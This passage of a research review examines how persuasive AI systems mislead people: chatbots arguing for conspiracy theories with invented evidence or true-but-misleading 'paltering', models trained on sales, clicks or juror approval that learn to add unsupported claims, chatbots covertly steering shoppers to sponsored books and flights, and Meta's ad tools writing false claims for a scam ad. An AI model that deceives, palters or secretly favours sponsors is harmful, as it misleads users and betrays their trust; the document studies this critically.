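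This comparison gives an estimate of how much false claims contribute to persuasion, because the chatbot's aim stayed the same while its freedom to lie changed. But the 62 percent estimate is too high, because the constrained chatbot didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the conversations where the chatbot followed the instruction, 64 percent of the standard model's effect remained.

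A rough calculation separates the two causes. If 14.8 percent of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.55, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. About four of the 7.35 points lost were therefore lost because accurate arguments were less persuasive, and a little over three because the chatbot sometimes argued against the conspiracy theory instead. On this estimate, false claims accounted for about a third of the chatbot's ability to mislead.

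Even the 64 percent figure is uncertain. It may be too high for conspiracy theories in general, because the chatbot probably changed sides most often on theories with the least true evidence, and the remaining conversations may have been about theories that are easier to defend honestly. An instruction to be truthful may also make a chatbot more cautious in tone, which could make it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to lying.

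The researchers also recruited people separately for each experiment, so they did not randomly assign anyone to the constrained or unconstrained chatbot. Participants averaged 48 years old in the experiment with the constraint and 59 in the one without it. Within the constrained experiment, Costello and colleagues did randomly assign which side people heard, and they compared only conversations in which the chatbot would have been willing to argue either side. Arguments for the theories moved people about three points less than arguments against them, with a margin of error from almost zero to six points.

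Still, this is a better test of the argument about the two vitamin companies than experiments in which writers had to use false material. Standard GPT-4o was free to use true claims, and more than three-quarters of its claims for conspiracy theories were not false. It was nevertheless more persuasive than the constrained version, so being allowed to lie helped, at least when the conclusion was usually false.

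### Accurate claims for a false conclusion

Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim in an argument from the "global" truth of the conclusion it supports. A chatbot arguing that governments secretly spray people to control them could truthfully say that aircraft seed clouds to make rain, and that the US Army secretly sprayed a chemical over St. Louis in the 1950s. Both claims are locally true, but they don't show that the white trails behind airliners are anything other than condensation.

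When the researchers checked the theories participants named, they classified 91 percent as false and 2 percent as true. So the constrained chatbot was mostly using accurate claims to lead people towards false beliefs, which Costello and colleagues describe as paltering. Paltering also occurred without the truth constraint. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average.

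The truth constraint therefore shows how much of an effect depends on false claims, not how much depends on false beliefs. Someone who hears about St. Louis and concludes that airliners are spraying her has a false belief, even though nobody told her anything false. To measure the effect of such mistakes, researchers would have to give people the missing facts and see whether they change their minds back.

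At the end of the experiments, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to GPT-4o, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Among those whose original conversation was with standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about three points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the original arguments persisted. One would expect this difference between persuasion through false beliefs and persuasion through true information.

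But besides supplying facts, the correction told people that the chatbot had probably deceived them, which gave them a reason to distrust everything it had said. GPT-4o may also have argued against the theory as a whole while correcting particular claims, which would explain why belief ended up lower than before the experiment. The correction also came immediately, from a model with access to exactly what people had heard. Listerine's corrections, by contrast, came after decades of advertising, and more than half of buyers still believed the old claims.

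### Four newer models

Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, all with their usual safeguards. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one model. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
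|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97 percent | 40.7 percent | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94 percent | 82.1 percent | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88 percent | 88.6 percent | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4 percent | 3.6 percent | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6 percent, so people believed the theory less after talking to it. It behaved as if it had a truth constraint, although the researchers hadn't given it one. The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. When they argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

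Among those three, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. A comparison of three models that differ in many other ways is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbots persuade better the more false claims they make.

### What people believe and what they would share

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share each one. Arguments against a theory lowered the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share a post opposing it by 22 points.

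Arguments for the theories had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion of people who would share a supporting post by just under 9 percentage points, though these increases might be due to chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguments against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguments for it.

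The gap was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction, so changes in belief don't explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Nobody published a post, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

This kind of truth advantage probably protects public debate better than it protects shoppers. Someone who half believes that cigarettes are deadly because of their additives may hesitate to say so online, but she can buy a packet of American Spirit without defending the idea to anyone.

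### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Conspiracy theories are unusual because one side has so little to say that is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, covers 707 British political issues on which both sides usually have something true to say. Its three experiments tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, and used another model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims.

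Telling chatbots to provide facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, moved them less than that.

But the settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

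- When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.
- For two models that anyone can download, one small and one large, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

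In the most persuasive combinations of settings, chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16 percent.

To test whether the chatbots persuaded people by lying, the researchers told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use information. The p-value was .157, which means a difference at least this large would appear about 16 percent of the time if the instruction to fabricate had no effect. So the experiment gives no sign that fabrication made the model more persuasive, but it doesn't show that fabrication made it less persuasive either.

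This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If each conversation contained 20 claims, that would be an average of one extra inaccurate claim every two conversations. A model that made many more inaccurate claims might have had a different effect.

The researchers also compared all the experimental conditions statistically. Once they allowed for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive. This fits the explanation that some chatbots were more persuasive because they made more claims, not because more of their claims were false. Suppose one chatbot makes 6 claims, of which 1 is false, and another makes 22, of which 7 are false. If the second persuades more people, the cause could be either the false claims or the total number of claims. To find out which, we would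 need a third chatbot that makes 22 claims, of which only 1 is false. If it persuaded as many people as the second, the number of claims would explain the difference.

A chatbot that produces as many relevant facts as it can may run out of ones it can state reliably and start making mistakes. The inaccurate claims would then be a by-product of whatever makes the chatbot persuasive, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy does not show that false claims persuade people.

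That is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that an inaccurate claim may work about as well as an accurate one. If so, lies help a persuader who doesn't have enough true things to say. This may be why being allowed to lie helped with conspiracy theories but not with politics. There are many true things to say for or against raising a tax, and very few in favour of the idea that the moon landings were faked.

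The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o made almost as many relevant, checkable claims with the truth constraint as without it. With the constraint, it made about 12 per conversation, averaged over both sides. The accurate claims it found for conspiracy theories were probably weaker as well as fewer.

### Tailoring the argument and choosing the audience

Some chatbots in the political experiments also had information about the person they were talking to, such as her original opinion, her reasons for it, her age and the party she supported. This personalisation made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point.

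That result concerns what a chatbot says to a given person, not how much a persuader could gain by choosing whom to talk to, as targeted advertisers do. Costello and colleagues estimated how much the same person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the chatbot argued for or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants hardest to move and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI moved more in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. A persuader who could identify the easiest quarter would gain far more than half a point.

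### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer chatbots with expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The main experiments used ten British policy questions. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The chatbots moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

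The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. A chatbot's typical reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited chatbots to human speed and length, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had practised against the chatbot that beat them.

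Accurate and inaccurate claims were again about equally associated with persuasion. People were also very poor at telling them apart. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). In experiments with written messages, readers often recognized clumsy lies, but spotting one false claim among 37 is much harder.

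The chatbots could also change what people did with real money. Participants in another experiment received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to a chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

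### Whether this happens outside experiments

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that this makes persuasion unusually easy, and that there is little sign of AI persuasion elsewhere. Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the people it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

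If that campaign had texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would have replied, and at most 340 would have had a long conversation. Even if the chatbot had moved each of those 340 by 13 points, the average change across all 100,000 would have been less than 0.05 points.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and did worse than the polls predicted. But this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations reached much of a real audience. That report is from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Successful covert operations might also be harder to find.

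In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods, a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI's advantage carries over to the real world, but thinks researchers understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that supported the comparison with expert persuaders. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reported cases of misuse, such as extremist groups using AI to expand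 recruitment, but notes that these cases don't show how effective such influence is.

Getting people's attention is also easier for a company whose chatbot they already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and someone who asks one which vitamins to buy has already started the conversation. A seller doesn't need the effect to last ten months if the customer can buy the vitamins during that conversation.

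## Advertising text from models trained on sales and clicks

In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, researchers told chatbots which side to argue and sometimes allowed them to invent evidence. An advertiser can instead have a model write thousands of advertisements, see which ones sell, and train the model to write more like them. If false claims increase sales, the model may learn to make them even though nobody asked it to.

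### Learning from simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran similar experiments on election speeches and social media posts, but the one on sales worked like this:

1. Each model read Amazon's descriptions of 1,024 electronic products and wrote two sales pitches for each. Its instructions told it to stay true to the description.
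2. Twenty simulated customers commented on the two pitches and chose which product to buy. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all the customers, using a short biography for each.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and threw the other away. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained and untrained models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and simulated customers chose between them.
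5. GPT-4o read each pitch alongside the product description and flagged those it considered unfair or deceptive.

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results are less dramatic.

| Model and training method | Share of customers won from the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative rise |
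|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3 percent | 2.28 percent | 2.41 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9 percent | 2.28 percent | 2.60 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1 percent | 0.91 percent | 1.43 percent | 57.1 percent |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5 percent | 0.91 percent | 1.27 percent | 39.6 percent |

The abstract's two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 percent is for Llama trained only on winning pitches, and the 14 percent is for Llama trained with text feedback. The 6.3 percent is also the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of customers exceeded half, rather than an increase in sales. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so an untrained model competing against itself would win half of them.

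The 14 percent rise is an increase from about 23 pitches flagged by GPT-4o in 1,024 to about 27, and even this small difference is doubtful. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. In two of the rounds it flagged 2.54 percent both before and after training. The average rose because of the other round, in which the share rose from 1.76 to 2.73 percent. The rise for Qwen trained on winning pitches, from about 9 pitches to 15, is more consistent across rounds.

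A pitch for a watch case contains one of the flagged kinds of claim. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it wrote that the case was soft, flexible silicone. Silicone appears nowhere in the product description. The case may well be silicone anyway, and the buyer's belief would then be true even though the model had no basis for the claim.

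### Whether the false claims caused the gains

The versions that made more false claims did not consistently win more customers, which suggests that the false claims were not what won them. Qwen's flagged pitches rose by half, but it won almost no extra customers. Llama won the most customers with the training method that increased its flagged pitches least.

The flagged pitches are also too few to explain the gain in the model's share. With text feedback, the proportion of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose by about 0.3 percentage points. If each of these extra pitches won every customer, when an honest pitch would have won half, they would add less than 0.2 points to the model's share, which actually rose by 5.9 points. Even if all the flagged pitches won every customer, they would add only 1.3 points. Nearly all the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o passed.

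Some of those pitches may still have misled people. GPT-4o was instructed to check whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, which doesn't directly test whether the pitch contradicts the product description. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches, but they and GPT-4o would probably both pass a pitch that mentions a camera's sharp lens and leaves out its poor battery. Training might have taught the models to select facts more cleverly, or just to write livelier prose.

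El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The share of flagged pitches from Llama with text feedback rose more clearly than before, from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and this time the rise appeared in all three rounds. Qwen with text feedback won slightly more customers than Llama did, but its share of flagged pitches barely increased.

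The share of pitches flagged rose at least slightly in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, so training on sales probably produces some false claims that nobody requested. These claims look more like a by-product of the training than the reason the pitches sold. The results for social media were less consistent. After training on simulated likes, the share of Qwen's posts containing figures that were not in the news article rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent with the same method.

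### From simulated customers to people

El and Zou also showed people 49 pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, almost the same share as among the simulated customers.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. It is weaker than 925 independent choices would be, because only 38 people made the choices and the statistical test treated each one as independent. It is also almost no evidence about false claims, because if 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches were deceptive, a set of 49 would contain about one.

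Nobody in the test spent money or received a watch case that turned out to be plastic. The simulated customers are even less like real shoppers, and one of their biographies is that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to catch false claims, and that a language model playing a customer may prefer text that resembles its own. They also point out that shoppers may soon have AI assistants buy things for them, which would make simulated customers quite realistic.

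### Harder training and more invention

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, these models could not order an investigation and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability.

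When the juror started at 10 percent, the prosecutor invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. It also became more persuasive. The smaller model raised the juror's probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Models that trained against this sceptical juror used false information in nearly every case, compared with 73 percent for those that trained against a juror who started at 50 percent. They also invented more when persuading a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on.

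False claims were among the tactics most closely associated with winning the juror over, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them. This evidence comes from comparing conversations, so it doesn't prove that the false claims themselves persuaded the juror, though it makes that more plausible than El and Zou's results do.

The larger effect may come from longer training and a harder task. A seller's Amazon description already presents a product's good points, so a model can write an appealing pitch without adding any claims. A prosecutor trying to convince a doubtful juror with a weak case runs out of evidence sooner, as does a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory.

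Wei and colleagues also gave the models the evidence and asked them whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising that these claims were false. Some of the inventions were therefore mistakes the model could not detect, and an advertiser who asked its model to check its own work might be wrongly told that its claims were true.

Penalising misleading tactics during training helped, especially when the researchers also listed acceptable tactics and gave the model some honest examples to copy. But somebody has to identify the misleading tactics first, which is manageable when the model may use only a short list of evidence and much harder when it is writing about the benefits of a vitamin.

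### AdLlama on Facebook

Meta has used a model trained on clicks, called AdLlama, to write advertisements for real businesses. On Facebook, an advertiser can type in text, ask for alternative versions, and choose which to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model.

Jiang and colleagues began with about 7 million pairs of advertisements written by people. Each pair had the same picture, title and target audience, and differed only in the main text. The wording therefore probably explained much of the difference in clicks, although the delivery system may also have shown the two advertisements to different people. They trained one model to predict which text had the higher click rate, and it was right about 57 percent of the time on new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then trained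 a second model to write text that the first one scored highly. With too much training, the text became repetitive or irrelevant even as its scores kept rising, so they used an earlier version of the model.

The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 versions of advertisements. Half the advertisers, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the other half got a model that Meta had trained to imitate examples of good advertising. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The confidence interval for that increase runs from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent.

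Better wording may not explain all of this, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their advertisements, which gave the delivery system more to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the advertisements were accurate. They mention invented content only as a problem with some of the machine-written examples used to train the earlier model, and their discussion of AdLlama's limitations covers creativity and tone but not truth. About 1,500 of the advertisers worked in health care, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, where replacing "may help" with "helps" can make a claim false. Advertisers had to approve each version and know their own products, so they may have caught some errors, but they may also have approved exaggerations that were flattering.

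### What the reward leaves out

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases are too rare to measure reliably for each advertisement. This choice affects which false claims the training can favour. Suppose an advertisement says that a vitamin pill prevents colds, but the seller's website says only that it contains vitamin C. A reader may click, notice the difference and leave without buying. Training on clicks would reward the false claim, but training on sales would not. Training on sales minus refunds would also discourage claims that customers discover are false after the product arrives. None of these methods would discourage a false claim that customers never discover is false, such as one about hormones in chicken.

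*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a chatbot that advises shoppers on retailers' websites. Tannenbaum's company, which sells Javo, trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations to prefer replies that came before progress towards a sale over replies that came before the customer left. The company also trained Javo not to make any claim missing from the retailer's catalogue.

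In a randomised trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, Javo raised revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, by 10 percent compared with no chatbot. Tannenbaum says that unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company had set beforehand. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that training a model on sales doesn't have to lead to many unsupported claims.

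Such a rule would still allow "no added hormones" on chicken, and training on sales would teach the chatbot to say it to shoppers who worry about hormones.

### Chatbots that promote sponsored books

A company can also get a persuasive chatbot without special training by telling an existing one what to promote. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest.

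After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before being told | Kept the book after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
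| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page. When the chatbot was told to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and more than three-quarters of them noticed no bias.

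The chatbots rarely used false claims to achieve this. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Plausible claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm, such as that a book was loved by critics, were 43 points more common. The chatbots also added warnings or reservations to the other books much more often, and described many of them only briefly and flatly. These two ways of playing down the alternatives best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them at random.

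For example, a chatbot might spend a paragraph on why a sponsored thriller suits someone who loves Agatha Christie, then call a rival book "a solid mystery, though a little slow". Nothing there is clearly false, but a reader who takes it as impartial advice has a false belief about why the chatbot prefers the first book, which matters when deciding how much weight to give its opinion.

The second decision gives some idea of how much depended on this belief. When the chatbot was told to persuade, about 152 of 404 people kept their book at first. Once they knew, 26 of them (roughly one in six) took the dollar instead, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had generated genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book stuck with that choice.

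That conclusion is too strong. Nearly two-thirds of participants had preferred a dollar to their book in the first place, and the figures include people who had chosen books that weren't sponsored. The researchers also offered a dollar rather than a different book, so someone who realised she would have preferred the other mystery would still keep the sponsored one if it was worth more than a dollar to her. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have been a better test.

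The condition with labels comes closer to that test, because people learned about the sponsorship before they chose. Without labels, persuasion raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over the chatbot that only listed them first. With the warning and labels, the increase was 28.7 points, about a sixth less. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers recruited the labels group separately, a few weeks later.

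Even with the labels and warning, only 40 percent said they had noticed any bias. The others may have seen the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. If so, the labels only weakly corrected the mistake, like the disclaimers on American Spirit advertisements, and more than a sixth of the effect may have depended on it.

### Advertisements in commercial chatbots

Companies have started to put advertising into chatbots and AI summaries. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertisements to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

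Placing an advertisement next to an answer is much like having the chatbot list sponsored books first, which had little effect. Letting the sponsor influence the answer itself is more worrying. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, when the instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight, most of 23 leading models recommended it, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* re-examines that work and reports that users can largely prevent this with a short request for a table. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table may help because it gives the same facts about every option, so it is harder for the model to praise one flight at length and dismiss the others in a few words. But people are unlikely to ask for a table unless they suspect the advice,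 and most users of Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbots suspected nothing.

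## Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms and who is shown them

The products in the earlier cases were real, and some people would have bought them without a false belief. A smoker who thinks American Spirit is safer may also like the taste. But anyone who knew an investment was fake would keep their money. Practically every sale in a scam depends on a false belief, so scams are the simplest case for asking whether an advertising system targets mistaken people.

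### What Meta estimated

In November and December 2025 the news agency Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it. Four findings matter most here:

- In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion.
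- It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These earned it about $7 billion a year.
- It banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain that the advertiser was committing fraud.
- Users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them.

Besides scams, the 10.1 percent estimate includes illegal gambling and banned products, whose buyers may know exactly what they are getting. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share was lower because many of the advertisements were legitimate. He declined to give a newer figure.

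The 15 billion is presumably the number of times advertisements appear on screens, not the number of separate advertisements. About 3.56 billion people use Meta's apps each day, according to the County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a Californian lawsuit against the company. That is an average of roughly four high-risk scam advertisements per person per day. Dividing the $7 billion by a year's views gives a price of about $1.28 per thousand views. At that price, a scammer who takes $500 from each victim covers the cost of advertising if one in 390,000 views leads to a payment.

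The 95 percent threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also lets many fraudulent advertisers stay. If the software accurately estimates that each of ten advertisers has a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, about nine of them are frauds, and all ten can keep advertising. In 2024 Meta began charging such advertisers more, a policy it called "penalty bids". Stone said the policy was meant to make them less competitive in auctions for advertising space, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

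Other rules were lenient too. Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could be flagged more than 500 times before being blocked. In early 2025 Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

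### How delivery software finds mistaken people

As with the chicken label, the delivery system can find mistaken people without anyone looking for them. With a scam, it could happen like this:

1. A scammer uploads an advertisement promising returns of 10 percent a week. He asks for as many sign-ups as possible and lets Meta choose the audience from all adults.
2. The delivery system shows the advertisement to some users and records who signs up.
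3. Nearly everyone who signs up thinks the offer might be real.
4. The system finds patterns in what these people have clicked on and bought before, and predicts that similar people are more likely to sign up.
5. The advertisement therefore wins more auctions when one of these people opens the app, and their sign-ups improve the predictions.

Suppose a million people use the platform, and 100,000 of them have clicked on get-rich-quick offers before. A scammer advertises a new one, which 30 percent of that group would believe, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. One in fifty of the people who see the offer and believe it signs up, and nobody else does. The sign-up rate is then 0.6 percent in the first group and 0.04 percent in the second. If the scammer offers $20 per sign-up, a view is worth 12 cents in the first group and 0.8 cents in the second. A shoe shop whose advertisement is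 worth 5 cents a view would lose to the scam in the first group but win in the second. The scam is therefore shown only to the first group, where 30 percent of people would believe it, compared with under 5 percent of all users.

Some of this account rests on documents and some of it is inference.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The system predicts each user's response from past behaviour | Meta's own public descriptions |
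| Users who click on scams are likely to see more | Meta's internal documents, according to Reuters, with no figure for how many more |
| People who respond to scams are mistaken | Almost certain for people who pay, less so for people who only click |
| Scams reach more mistaken people than they would by chance | Inference from the other claims |
| Meta deliberately uses its knowledge of who is vulnerable to help scammers | An allegation in lawsuits that Meta disputes |

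County of Santa Clara quotes two public posts by Meta about how it selects advertisements. One describes Andromeda, which narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand candidates for each user. Other models then predict which of those are worth showing. The second post describes GEM, a newer model that learns from a longer history of each user's activity, including their interactions with advertisements. Neither post mentions scams, but the county infers that someone who has engaged with a cryptocurrency scam will see more of them.

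The weakest step in the argument is treating a click as a sign that someone has made a mistake. People also click on scams because they are curious or suspicious, and a scammer who asks the system for clicks will reach some of these people, though fewer than if the scammer asks for sign-ups or payments. The system may also just be matching advertisements to people's interests. Reuters reports that Meta's documents attributed the repeat advertisements to interest-based personalisation, and someone who likes cryptocurrency will see both honest and fraudulent advertisements about it.

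*Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a class action that alleges a particularly cruel version of this targeting, in which Meta steered victims of crypto scams toward ads for recovery scams. These scams offer to get back money that the victim lost to an earlier scam. If the allegation is true, it fits both explanations, because losing money to a scam shows that someone has fallen for one before and also gives them a real interest in recovering the money.

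If the first explanation is right, penalty bids reduce the number of people who see a scam, but the people who still see it are the ones most likely to believe it. Suppose the penalty halves the scammer's effective bid. For the group worth 12 cents a view, the bid falls to 6 cents and still beats the shoe shop's. For a less credulous group worth 8 cents, it falls to 4 cents and loses.

User reports are also a poor measure of progress, because people who believe an offer don't report it. Stone said that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Those removals may explain much of the fall, but better targeting can also reduce reports. In the example with a million users, the share of viewers who see through the scam falls from about 95 percent to 70 percent once the system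 has found its audience. If only those viewers report the scam, reports per view fall by about a quarter while the scam does more harm.

### A reporter's test advertisement

The platform can also change an advertisement's content. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought advertisements in which he asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. He bought them through agencies that resell access to Meta's advertising accounts. He told the agencies that he wanted to run banned advertisements, and none objected.

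Meta's software offered Horwitz ten AI-made versions of his ad. One promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no system and his original ad had only asked a question. The software recommended approving all ten so it could test them and move his money to whichever did best. He refused, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters' rule against false statements.

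El and Zou's models also added claims that nobody had asked for, but their customers were simulated. Here a commercial tool offered false claims to somebody openly testing a scam. This is only one case, and advertisers could reject the tool's suggestions, though a dishonest one would have had little reason to. If the advertiser accepted them, the platform would have been choosing both the wording and the audience according to what got results.

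Horwitz's own version reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries. One came from a man in North Carolina who had seen it while "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told everyone who wrote to him that such returns were too good to be true.

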